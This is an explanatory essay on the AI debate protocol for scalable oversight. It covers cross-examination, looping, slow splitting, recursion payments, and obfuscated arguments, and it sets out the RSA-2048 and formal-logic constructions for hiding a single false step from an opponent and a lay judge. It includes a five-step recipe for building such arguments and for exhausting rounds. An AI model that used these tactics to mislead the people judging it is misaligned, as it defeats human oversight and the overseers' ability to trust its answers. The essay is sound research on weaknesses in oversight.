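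The same reader saw that this creates another problem. A challenger could ask a question so obscure and irrelevant to the debate that two honest people might well answer it differently, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Another reader replied that the original guessing rule handled this better. If one player says "dog" and the other says "canine", a person can see that the difference doesn't matter, while a strict comparison of the answers would count it as a contradiction.

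Saved copies of AI systems have a similar weakness, because the opponent can ask a question several times and show the judge only the most damaging answer. If an honest debater's copies misunderstand a confusing question one time in ten, the opponent has about a 65% chance of getting at least one bad answer in ten attempts. The judge, who is instructed to rule against a debater if there is compelling evidence that they misled, then has to decide whether the inconsistency matters. A judge who is too strict will punish honest slips, but one who is too lenient will let dishonest debaters off, since a debater caught in a real contradiction will probably say that it's irrelevant.

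Yes-or-no questions also let a debater and their partner avoid ever disagreeing, simply by answering "yes" to everything. Readers suggested two remedies. The first is to reverse the question at random, so that one player hears "is the animal a dog?" and the other hears "is the animal not a dog?" This works only if the players can't tell which version they have, and it limits the challenger to questions that are easy to reverse. The second makes use of the answer, which becomes part of the debate. The honest debater can word the question so that "yes" helps their own case, for instance by asking whether the displacement includes the air. A debater who says "yes" to this has accepted a reading under which the displacement doesn't increase. The second remedy seems better to me, though the person who suggested it still thought there was "something weird" about the situation.

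Barnes and colleagues also worried about training. A dishonest debater does best when its answers agree with those of its own copies but the opponent, another copy of the same model, can't predict them. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which teammates lose unless they both make the same move, and can't agree on one in secret. A team that always plays rock loses to a team that always plays paper, which loses to a team that always plays scissors. A single player can be unpredictable by choosing at random, but two teammates who each do this will match only a third of the time.

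They think the cross-examination game likewise has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to keep. Training might then produce strange or unstable behaviour instead of settling on honesty, and they offer no remedy. The problem should be smaller if honest answers reliably win, because an honest debater doesn't need to be unpredictable, but the experiments had not yet established whether honest answers do.

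### Writing everything down first

A reader of Barnes and Christiano's later update suggested a stricter rule. Before the debate, both debaters write out their entire arguments in language the judge can understand, and each reads the other's. During the debate they can quote short passages. If the honest debater quotes a passage and says nothing supports it, the dishonest debater has to point to the sentences that do.

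This does most of what cross-examination is meant to do, without any copies. The dishonest debater can't decide later what the argument was, because all of it is already written down. A long argument can still be imprecise and use "the iceberg's displacement" in two senses, but the honest debater could quote both passages. A debater with unlimited space also has no good excuse for leaving a crucial term undefined, so the judge could be much stricter about ambiguity than in a debate with 250-character arguments.

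The reply to this suggestion was that it works and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but applies only to arguments short enough for the debaters to write down. If they have to write out the whole argument and can do only a polynomial amount of work, the method covers a class of problems called MA, after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it. For a problem in MA, a correct answer has a proof of polynomial length that a fast checker using random numbers accepts with probability above two thirds. The checker accepts any purported proof of a wrong answer with probability below one third.

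Barnes and Christiano had reached the same limit by a different argument. They argued that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify, even with cross-examination. Writing everything down therefore gives up less than it first appears to. They still considered the limit serious, because experts can justifiably be 90% confident of many things without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

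In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept this limit and ask how little human judgement a debate then needs. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, and that the judge does far less work than the debaters. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step does not follow from the steps it depends on, and the honest debater can find it by running the computation and comparing the results.

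For a computation of T steps, this takes the honest debater work proportional to T log T, only a little more than doing the computation once. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is, and the honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a halving version, in which the judge has to check the machine's full state at about log T points. Writing out the whole computation means the judge never has to read a full state, so the dishonest debater can't exploit states that are too big to describe.

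They also adapt the method to questions on which human judges disagree. In their example, an AI debater reviews the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. It excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it clearly flawed. If the other debater disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 75%. The method works only if small errors in such probabilities have little effect on the final answer.

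The judge may need to read only a small part of what a debater writes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge has to read when one debater writes out the value of every gate in a logic circuit. The judge reads the location of the alleged error, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. They also call this procedure "cross-examination", although nobody questions a saved copy.

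Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, secure a similar commitment from a single AI system. They doubt that two debaters will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful, so they drop the opponent and let the judge make spot checks. In an early version of their protocol, the system could choose between many slightly different records of its earlier steps after learning which entries the judge wanted to see. To prevent this, they have the system send checksums at the start, which are short values calculated from the full records, and later prove that the records match them. The judge doesn't have to read the full records. This version works only for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. A checksum also prevents the system only from changing what a record contains, not from changing what it meant by an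 English phrase in that record.

All of these methods still require somebody to produce the whole computation. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about the doubly-efficient protocol, explains why this may be impractical. A language model might solve a problem quickly using shortcuts learned from its training data, while a version that people could check step by step might be as long as the training data. The debaters could save work by expanding only the steps they dispute, but they would then need several rounds again, which a dishonest debater can try to use up.

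## Repeating questions and using up the rounds

A recursive debate needs a rule for choosing which disputed point to debate next. The organisers can't leave the choice to the honest debater, because they don't know which debater that is. Barnes and Christiano considered letting each debater propose a point and picking one of the two at random, so that the honest debater's choice is used about half the time.

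But this rule allows a tactic Barnes and Christiano call looping. Whenever the dishonest debater gets control, it asks the same question again and zooms into that, so the debate can go on indefinitely without reaching a claim the judge can understand. A debater can do this without lying or knowing any physics. Barnes and Christiano list looping among the problems they had dealt with, but they don't describe a debate in which anyone did it, so it is safer to treat it as a weakness in the rule than as a tactic they observed.

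### How many rounds a loop costs

The damage depends on how far back the loop goes. As an illustration, suppose the error is 10 useful rounds away and a coin toss decides who controls each round. The honest debater uses every round they control to get one step closer to the error, and the dishonest debater uses every round they control to loop.

A loop that only repeats the current question wastes a round. The honest debater needs to win 10 tosses, which takes 20 rounds on average. With a depth limit of 20, the debater falls short about 41% of the time. This drops to about 2% with a limit of 30 and about 0.03% with a limit of 40. The organisers can therefore deal with this kind of loop just by allowing more rounds.

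Extra rounds help much less if the dishonest debater can return to an earlier question. If each loop undoes one round of progress, the honest debater needs 110 rounds on average. If each loop returns to the original question, undoing all progress, the honest debater has to win 10 tosses in a row, which takes 2,046 rounds on average. This is because one win takes 2 rounds on average, and the average for each longer run is double the sum of the previous average and 1, giving 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on. With a limit of 40 rounds, the honest debater would then reach the error less than 2% of the time.

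Taking turns instead of tossing a coin would solve the mild version, since 20 rounds would always be enough. But it would make the severe version worse, because the honest debater would never get more than one step from the start.

A ban on repeated questions would stop only a debater who disguises the repetition badly. Anyone can see that asking for the primes up to 20 is the same as asking for the primes below 21, but a lay judge may not notice that two differently worded questions about buoyancy are equivalent.

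### Splitting that barely shrinks

A debater can also waste rounds without repeating anything. Suppose a debater makes an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is wrong. If they split the disputed part in half each round, the debate reaches a single step in 10 rounds. If they instead split off one trivial step per round, 1,014 steps remain after 10 rounds, and isolating the error could take 1,023 rounds.

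Slow splitting is hard to object to because each split is a well-formed decomposition, even though the larger part is only slightly easier to settle than the claim it came from. The honest debater can correctly pick the larger part every time and still run out of rounds.

So it isn't enough for the parts to be easier. It isn't enough for them to be smaller by a fixed amount either, since removing ten steps per round would still take more than 100 rounds. Each part has to be at most a fixed fraction of the size of its parent. If that fraction is r and the argument has N steps, at most N × r<sup>d</sup> steps remain after d rounds. The debate is sure to reach a single step once d is at least log N divided by log(1/r). For 1,024 steps, this comes to:

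- 10 rounds if no part is more than half the size of its parent
- 25 rounds if parts can be up to three quarters of the size
- 66 rounds if they can be up to nine tenths
- 690 rounds if they can be up to 99 hundredths

Under the same formula, a short debate requires decompositions with many parts. With a limit of 5 rounds, no part can be more than a quarter of its parent, so every decomposition needs at least four parts.

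This rule is easy to enforce for a computation, because anyone can count the steps, but a claim in English has no steps to count. "The iceberg displaces its own weight of water" is a short sentence, but it may take more rounds to convince a layperson of it than of a long sentence about the shape of the tub. The judge can't measure a claim's size from its wording, because the size depends on an argument the judge hasn't seen and may not understand. The opponent can probably estimate it, but a dishonest opponent would complain that every honest split was lopsided, and settling those complaints would use up more rounds.

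Abram Demski (2020) asked in *How should AI debate be judged?* what a judge should do with claims that nobody has challenged, and Paul Christiano suggested a rule that needs no umpire. If no rounds remain, the judge gives a best guess based on what the debaters have said. If N + 1 rounds remain and nobody challenges anything, the judge assumes that each debater could have defended each of their statements in a debate of N rounds. In effect, the rule measures a claim by the number of rounds needed to defend it, and the debater who makes the claim is responsible for getting that number right.

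A debater who splits claims slowly does badly under this rule, because its last claim is still large and unsupported when the rounds run out. Christiano doesn't want the judge to reply "Yup, checks out" unless the last claims are self-evident. If they aren't, the judge should be very unsure about them, and therefore about everything that rests on them. An honest debater can plan ahead and make only claims that it can support in the remaining rounds.

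This seems more workable than asking someone to measure English sentences, but it has two gaps. First, it doesn't settle what a judge can infer when two conflicting answers are both defensible in a debate of a given length, which Christiano called "basically the open research question". Second, it assumes that debaters can defend their claims, which isn't true early in training, when they haven't yet learned to challenge each other's bad claims.

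### Arguments that never reach the bottom

Some arguments would not reach a leaf even with unlimited rounds. A participant in an online exchange about debate and similar methods gave the example of an AI system that justifies "8 − 5 = 2" by citing "2 + 5 = 8", and justifies "2 + 5 = 8" by citing "8 − 5 = 2". Both statements are false, but each follows from the other. If the equations were long enough, a person could check the rearrangement but could not check either answer.

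A second example from the exchange shows that a shrinking budget doesn't prevent this. It concerns a chain of people who can each pass a question on to the next person:

1. The first person has a budget of 3 and has to answer "What is 100 + 100?" They ask the second person "What is 2 × 100?"
2. The second person has a budget of 2 and asks the third person "What is 100 + 100?"
3. The third person has a budget of 1, can't ask anyone else, and says 150.

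Each person then passes the answer 150 back up the chain. Nobody made a mistake in passing the question on, since 100 + 100 is the same as 2 × 100. A larger budget doesn't help, because each step uses up some of the budget without making the question any smaller, so the extra people would keep swapping the same two questions until the last one guessed.

The proposed remedy was to require each question to be smaller than the one before it, so that no question can depend on itself. This is easy when adding up a long list of numbers, because each question can cover half of the previous list. One participant thought that a person could in principle arrange this for anything a computer can calculate. Another replied that people wouldn't manage it in practice, because outside arithmetic it usually isn't clear which of two questions is simpler. This is the same difficulty as measuring the size of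 a claim in English, and nobody in the exchange had a solution.

A debater can see every round so far and point out the circle, whereas the third person in the chain can't see that the first started with the same question. This works only if the circle is short enough to fit in the debate. The participant who made this point hoped that longer circles would end in a stalemate rather than a dishonest win, and that most important questions could be settled in fairly short debates. They also hoped that an honest debater might win by saying early on that the question can't be decided in the time allowed. This seems optimistic, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument.

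Demski worried more about arguments that go on forever without repeating themselves, with each claim resting on a new one. A ban on circular arguments wouldn't catch these, and a rule that each claim must be easier than the last wouldn't catch all of them. Suppose the judge can settle claims of difficulty 1 or less, and the debater offers claims of difficulty 2, then 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and so on. Each claim is easier than the last, but all of them stay above 1, so the judge can never settle any of them. Requiring each claim's difficulty to be at most a fixed fraction of its parent's would rule this out, if anyone could measure difficulty that precisely.

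### Paying to choose where to zoom

Barnes and Christiano's solution to looping is to make debaters give up a small amount of their score to choose where the debate goes next. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to do this. If neither is willing, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater loses the points and chooses. If both are willing, the organisers pick one of them at random to do so.

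The payment discourages looping only if debaters care about their exact score. A debater who cares only about winning would give up any number of points for a better chance of a win. Barnes and Christiano had another reason to train debaters to maximise their expected score, because debaters need to be able to state probabilities. Suppose the honest estimate for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The dishonest debater looks slightly better in the 98% of cases where the claim is true, so debaters trained only to win would learn to exaggerate.

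Barnes and Christiano instead use a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's estimate over the other's. The dishonest debater gains a little when the claim is true but loses heavily when it is false. With natural logarithms, the honest debater comes out ahead by about 0.086 on average. The payment for each round must be small enough to preserve this advantage. If settling the claim takes ten rounds and the honest debater makes every payment, payments of 0.01 would add up to 0.1, which is more than its average gain.

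When someone described the payments in the online exchange, another participant objected that they would penalise the honest debater, who would have to pay to follow a circular argument around and expose it. The reply was that the honest debater doesn't need to follow it, because the judge doesn't trust a claim by default unless both debaters agree on it.

If the dishonest debater makes a claim with only circular support, the honest debater gives a different answer and declines to zoom in, which would lower its score. If the dishonest debater also declines, the judge sees two conflicting answers and has no reason to trust the dishonest one. If it instead zooms into its own argument, it loses a little of its score each time and never reaches a leaf that it wins.

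But if the dishonest debater disputes an honest claim whose support does reach a leaf, the honest debater can pay for each round until the argument reaches that leaf, and win. An argument that goes on forever, like a circular one, loses to an argument that ends, and it draws with an answer that has no support.

Because the judge distrusts disputed claims by default, the honest debater doesn't have to spend rounds refuting every circular argument the dishonest debater could invent. But distrust alone can give the honest debater only a draw. To win, the honest debater needs an argument that reaches a leaf and enough rounds to complete it.

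### How large the payment should be

Barnes and Christiano call the payment small but give no figure and report no test of different sizes. A rough calculation shows why the size matters. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Assume also that the depth limit is twice the number of useful rounds, that a loop wastes only one round, and that the dishonest debater decides at the start whether to loop at every opportunity or not at all.

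If the error is 10 useful rounds away, looping gives the dishonest debater about a 41% chance of turning a loss into a draw. That chance is worth about 0.21 points, but looping takes about nine payments on average, so it stops being worthwhile once each payment is above about 0.023 points. The honest debater has to make 10 payments to turn a draw into a win, which is worth half a point, so reaching the error is worthwhile only if each payment is below 0.05 points. A payment of 0.03 points, between these two limits, would work well.

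| Useful rounds needed | Depth limit | Payment above which looping isn't worthwhile | Most the honest debater can afford per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.0024 | 0.005 |

No single deduction per round works for both rows. At 0.03 per round, an honest debater with a 100-round argument would lose 3 points to gain half a point, so it would give up. A deduction of 0.004 works for the 100-round argument, but in the shorter debate it would let a dishonest debater loop throughout, losing less than 0.04 points and gaining about 0.21.

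The organisers could set the payment according to how long the argument should take, but to work that out they would again have to measure claims in ordinary language. They could also refund the winner's payments. An honest debater who was sure of winning could then afford a long argument, much as a party to a blockchain dispute can put up a deposit it expects to get back. A debater who wasn't sure the judge would understand the last step would still risk losing its payments.

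A debater's payments depend on the depth of an argument, not its total size, so they are smaller than they may look. An argument of 1,024 steps takes only 10 rounds if the debaters halve it each time. A small payment therefore does little harm to a debater who can split claims evenly. The payments are hardest on honest arguments that form a long chain, where each step depends on the one before and nobody can state an intermediate conclusion in words the judge understands.

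Payments also have a use outside looping, since a debater can pay for another round to answer an objection that arrives late.

### When the rounds run out

If both debaters keep paying until the depth limit, the judge still has to decide. In the example with a limit of 20, the honest debater runs out of rounds only if it controlled 9 or fewer, so the dishonest debater must have controlled and paid for at least 11. A draw therefore leaves the dishonest debater at least two payments behind. This gives the honest debater a small advantage, but a dishonest debater who was otherwise certain to lose would gladly accept that deficit.

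The outcome may also be worse than a draw. Under Christiano's rule, a judge with no rounds left uses their best guess, and Christiano notes that a disagreement remaining at that point gives the judge no information. The judge then relies on whatever they would have thought from reading the claims. This is a problem for questions like the physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues picked because they are hard for judges. If a judge guesses wrong 60% of the time, a dishonest debater who uses up the rounds wins more often than not.

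Demski suggested hiding the limit by giving the debate the same chance of ending after every round, mainly to stop a debater from saving an indefensible statement for the end. This would also make stalling harder to plan, but it would cut off honest arguments too. If the chance of stopping is 5% before each round, the average debate lasts 19 rounds, yet about 40% of debates end before completing the tenth. Even if nobody looped, an honest debater that needed 10 rounds to reach an error would fail about as often as it does against a looping opponent with a fixed limit of 20 rounds. Christiano replied that debate "really doesn't seem to work" with a random ending.

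Christiano also described a change to the OpenAI rules that would discourage stalling in a different way. A dispute over a subclaim would no longer decide the whole debate. After settling it, the debaters would return to the original question and could make new arguments. A debater who had made an untenable claim would eventually be penalized for it, on top of any points lost on the subclaim. This would give a debater caught making such a claim some reason to concede, though returning to the original question also takes rounds.

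### A debater who always has a reply

All of these rules assume that a dishonest debater eventually runs out of convincing things to say. Demski questioned this in the December 2020 post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. A judge who can be misled may find almost any argument convincing until someone answers it. If a dishonest debater can always produce another convincing reply, the judge's opinion will flip back and forth, and the winner will be whoever happens to speak last. That gives the losing side about an even chance of winning, which is much better than conceding.

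Demski proposed a scoring system to make conceding more attractive. The debaters take turns, and the judge assesses each reply as soon as it is made, assuming for the moment that nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point when its reply seems to defeat the previous argument and loses 2 points when the opponent seems to defeat one of its arguments. A debater who concedes loses no further points.

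The penalty must be larger than the reward because the debate might end before the opponent can answer. Suppose this happens 10% of the time and the opponent always refutes a false reply if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1 point, a false reply earns 1 point and loses 0.9 on average, so a debater should always try it. With a penalty of 2 points, the average loss rises to 1.8, so the debater does better to concede.

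Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that this can backfire. If the first debater lies, the second might expect it to have a convincing answer to any honest refutation. The second debater would then risk losing 2 points by telling the truth, so it might concede to the lie. Demski reckoned that honesty is the better strategy only if an honest refutation is less than 50% likely to draw a convincing dishonest rebuttal, and called this "a pretty high bar".

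Shah also argued that no scoring system could fix the worst case, in which every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply. Nothing in the debate then distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, so lying can work just as well as telling the truth. If all arguments end within the number of rounds allowed, the honest debater gets the last word because the dishonest one has nothing convincing left to say. If most arguments end but a few go on forever, honesty is usually the better strategy, but a debater can sometimes lie without doing any worse.

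Demski accepted this and added a note to the post conceding that it gave little reason to prefer the new scoring system. If a debater can argue forever, no choice of scores could solve the problem. Demski still preferred a weaker assumption than Shah's, namely that convincing dishonest replies may always exist but are harder to find than honest ones. Training might then settle on honesty before the debaters learn to find the dishonest replies.

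Recursion payments wouldn't stop such a debater either. They discourage paying for rounds that don't change the judge's mind, but a debater who always has a convincing reply changes it in every round it pays for.

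## Splitting a false claim into parts nobody can check

An honest debater can defeat an argument with many parts if they can find the false one. Each round halves the argument, so a debater who always knows which half to pick can find the one bad step among 1,024 in ten rounds. A debater who has to guess finds it in about one debate out of 1,024. In the rest, the judge sees a correct step and rules for the dishonest side.

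If the opponent can't find the error, a dishonest debater can commit to every claim and split the argument evenly, without dodging questions, shifting meanings or wasting rounds. The debater doesn't need to know where the error is, and not knowing helps, because the opponent is usually a copy of the same model and would know too.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

The standard example relies on the fact that a computer can show a number is composite without finding its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2<sup>n−1</sup> by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2<sup>90</sup> by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which applies a stricter version of this check, is fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits. Nobody has published a comparably fast way for ordinary computers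 to find the factors.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this problem in which the dishonest debater claims that a large composite number N is prime. The debater divides the numbers up to N into q intervals and claims that none contains a factor of N. When the opponent picks an interval, the debater divides it into q smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The claims are definite and relevant, together they imply that N is prime, and they cover fewer numbers each round. The honest debater has run the Miller–Rabin test and knows that some interval contains a factor, but picking the right interval in every round would amount to factoring N.

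Barnes and Christiano use just two parts: N has no prime factor less than X, and it has none greater than X. As stated, this split wouldn't hide the error. If N is the product of two different primes, one is below its square root and the other is above, so the upper claim is false whenever X is below the square root and the lower claim is false whenever X is above it. The honest debater can therefore always name a false half. The example works if the claims cover only the numbers up to the square root, where exactly one of the two primes lies.

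The number in the example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes that a security company published as a challenge. Halving the range of candidates each round would take roughly a thousand rounds to isolate the smaller prime. In September 2026, an engineer factored a 260-digit number from the same series. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explains that anyone could confirm the result with a single division. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a 270-digit number followed 16 days later. Neither result puts RSA-2048 within reach. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes unconfirmed talk that an AI company has found a much faster method. Such a method would let the honest debater find the false interval, so the example would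 no longer work, but the general tactic still would.

### Two debaters with the same complaint

The honest debater can also argue directly that RSA-2048 is composite. They run a primality test on it, show the result, and prove that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a lemma and an argument that the lemma implies the test is correct.

The dishonest debater can reply that this proof contains a mistake they can't locate, which is also what the honest debater says about the intervals. Whichever argument the debate explores, it ends at a step that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Every step the judge could check is correct in the honest argument, and almost every step is correct in the dishonest one.

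The judge therefore learns very little from checking a few steps. Suppose the judge thinks an argument of 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain one hidden error. Finding that a randomly chosen step is correct should lower the probability of an error from 50% to 49.98%. After 512 correct steps, the probability is still 33%.

The judge can't solve this with a simple rule about whom to believe. Trusting an argument whenever the final subclaim checked is true would mean accepting nearly every obfuscated argument. But if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it contains an error somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat every long honest argument by making the same claim.

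Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA-2048 example would defeat debate in practice. The proof about the primality test is fairly short, and one reader asked why the judge couldn't check all of it. The honest debater could also point out that finding a mistake in a short proof is much easier than factoring the number. The dishonest debater's failure to find a mistake is therefore good evidence that the proof is sound, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor is no evidence that the number is prime. An obfuscated argument becomes dangerous when the honest debater can't explain a difference like this to the judge. Barnes and Christiano note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so failing to find a mistake isn't always good evidence that there is none.

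### A recipe for hiding an error

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building such arguments.

1. The debater starts with the answer they have to defend, which may or may not be true.
2. They choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. They make sure that the subclaim is substantive, so that assuming it when it is false would really help their case, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
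4. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. They repeat this many times.

If the answer is wrong, the error is in the subclaim or in the step from the subclaim to the answer. The opponent would know to attack the subclaim if it were almost certainly false, or the inference if the subclaim were almost certainly true. When the subclaim has a 50% chance of being true, the opponent can't tell which to attack. The factoring example works the same way. "There is no factor in the lower half of the range" is certainly true if N is prime, and with a suitable dividing line it is true about half the time if N is composite.

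The OpenAI rules let an honest debater express that two claims can't both be true without knowing which is false. Debaters answer each question assuming that its author's earlier answers were right, so the honest debater can give the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second no chance if the first is true. But this doesn't reveal which claim is false. If the debate moves on to the second claim, both sides have to assume the first, even if it was the false one. After many rounds, the dishonest debater may be allowed to assume many substantial false claims, and with enough of those, almost any conclusion is easy to defend.

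### The same recipe in logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, which makes it possible to check that exactly one part is false. The dishonest debater has to defend a false claim F. They pick a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and make two claims:

- **1.** A is true.
- **2.** If A is true, then F is true.

They then pick two more uncertain statements, B and C, and use them to support these claims:

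- **1.1.** If B is true, then A is true.
- **1.2.** If 1.1 is true, then A is true.
- **2.1.** If C is true, then claim 2 is true.
- **2.2.** If 2.1 is true, then claim 2 is true.

In logic, an "if… then" statement is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. Suppose A is true. Then 1.1 and 1.2 are true, because each ends in a true statement. Claim 2 is false, because A is true and F is false. If C is true, 2.1 is false because it starts from a true statement and ends in a false one, and 2.2 is true because it starts from a false statement. If C is false, 2.1 is true and 2.2 is false.

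Now suppose A is false. Claim 2 is then true, and so are 2.1 and 2.2. By the same reasoning, the error is in 1.1 if B is true and in 1.2 if B is false.

| A | Statement that decides where the error is | The only false part |
|---|---|---|
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |

Each of the four parts has a one in four chance of being the false one, if learning whether A is true wouldn't make B or C any less uncertain.

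Statement 1.1 is equivalent to "A or not B", and 1.2 to "A or B". If A is true, both statements are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and B determines which. The debater can split any other claim in the same way with a new uncertain statement, so a false claim leads to exactly one false leaf however far the splitting goes.

The iceberg example shows that a debater can hide an error without relying on any special property of prime numbers. The debater needs only a supply of statements whose truth neither side knows. The example is artificial, though, and a judge could fairly object that "A or B" is no easier to settle than A.

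### The odds of finding the error by luck

In each round of the logical construction, a debater who picks at random has a 1 in 2 chance of picking the false part, so the chance of picking it every time in k rounds is 1 in 2<sup>k</sup>. If each false claim has q parts and only one is false, the chance is 1 in q per round and 1 in q<sup>d</sup> over d rounds. With ten parts per claim, it falls to 1 in 1,000 after three rounds. Splitting the whole range up to N into intervals, rather than stopping at the square root, improves the debater's odds a little because up to two intervals can contain a factor.

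Repeating the debate can expose the flaw, but it takes many runs. If the choices are random, the organisers would need about 2,360 debates to have a 90% chance of finding one false leaf among 1,024, which is more than twice the number of leaves. Training would be slow for the same reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer would have to run about q<sup>d</sup> debates before the honest debater caught the flaw once. Until then, the judge would reward the dishonest answer.

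Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument as unable to do better than random guessing. In real arguments, the honest debater will often have some idea of where the error is, but a vague idea doesn't help much over many rounds. If a debate has ten rounds and each splits the claim into two parts, a debater who picks the false part 60% of the time reaches the error in only 0.6% of debates. One who picks it 90% of the time reaches the error in 35%. Reaching it in 90% of debates takes about 99% accuracy in each round.

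The odds are this poor because a single false part can make the whole argument wrong. If an argument fails only when at least a tenth of its leaves are false, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding a false one. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument.

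### Argument trees from the physics debates

Cryptographers choose problems like factoring because they are hard to solve, so the example doesn't show that errors are easy to hide in ordinary subjects. The OpenAI physics debates provide evidence that they are. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

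Barnes and Christiano set these arguments out as trees. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the questions below it are meant to support the dishonest one. In one tree, for instance, answering "yes" to two subquestions is supposed to establish that "It speeds up" is the right answer to the question above. Near the top of the trees, they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it other than looking at every node. A reader noticed that in one example, the honest debater had spread their doubt evenly over the parts, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

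Honest arguments looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano drew two partial trees of honest arguments, each with around 30 nodes when less than half the tree was expanded. The debaters also disagreed very little about the leaves, with the largest disagreement being between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

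A rough calculation shows how such a small gap can matter. Suppose an argument has 30 independent steps, and the honest debater gives each a 99.9% chance of being correct while the dishonest debater gives each 96%. The two differ by only about four percentage points at each step, but the whole argument has a 97% chance of being free of errors by the honest debater's estimates and a 29% chance by the dishonest debater's. Under the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier, a judge would have to be about 98.9% sure the step is correct to expect the honest estimate to score better. If the step does turn out to be correct, the honest debater gains only about 0.04, which four recursion payments of 0.01 would cancel out.

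Another honest argument, about three icebergs, had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide one particular node. To fix this, the honest debater would have had to restructure that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the surrounding air.

### What nobody tested

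This evidence is weaker than later papers sometimes suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments. Barnes was more cautious, telling Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that people can do this. They had made up a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that someone could become good at making them with practice. Barnes didn't think this should necessarily convince other people that the problem was real.

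The team also had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaw in the arguments. This matters because a physicist new to an argument might find in an hour a flaw that the team could not. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving physicists a mixture of honest and obfuscated trees, then measuring how often they chose the branch with the error and how often they could tell which kind of tree they had.

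People used the tactic in a few debates, including free-text ones. It was hard to tell how much it helped in those, because free text gave the dishonest debater many other ways to win.

However, Barnes pointed out that models might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, treats obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail. That seems a reasonable precaution, given how well the mathematics of the problem holds up, but the experiments don't show how often trained debaters would discover the tactic.

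### Why a ban on long arguments fails

The obvious rule is to ban long arguments that fail if any one step is wrong. There is a good case for it, since the chance of finding an error by luck falls quickly as the tree grows. A debater with no idea where the error is could find it in a tree with only eight leaves by trying them all.

But the rule would also ban the honest physics arguments, which ran to dozens of nodes and in which an error in any of many places could undermine the whole argument. A strict size limit would also rule out the very large arguments that zooming was meant for.

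A rule could instead require debaters to give the reasoning that led them to their answer. An obfuscated argument usually wouldn't qualify, because its author reached the answer some other way or was assigned it. But honest debaters often can't give their real reasoning either. A physicist may see at once that the water level stays the same, using shortcuts built up over years. The judge doesn't share those shortcuts, so the physicist has to justify them or construct a longer argument without them. That longer argument may be as unfamiliar to the physicist as to anyone else, so they may struggle to find errors in it.

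### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

An honest debater may see that an argument looks wrong without knowing where the error is. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater start a debate about that. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step. It would work for the factoring example, where the honest debater can explain why searching the intervals is much harder than checking a proof.

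In physics, the honest debater's reasons may be much harder to explain. Barnes gave the example of someone who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will be messier than another. Barnes might notice that a mechanics argument used forces where energy would usually be simpler, but would have no idea which strategies were reasonable in quantum physics. A lay judge is in that position for every topic. The dishonest debater can also claim that years of experience point the other way.

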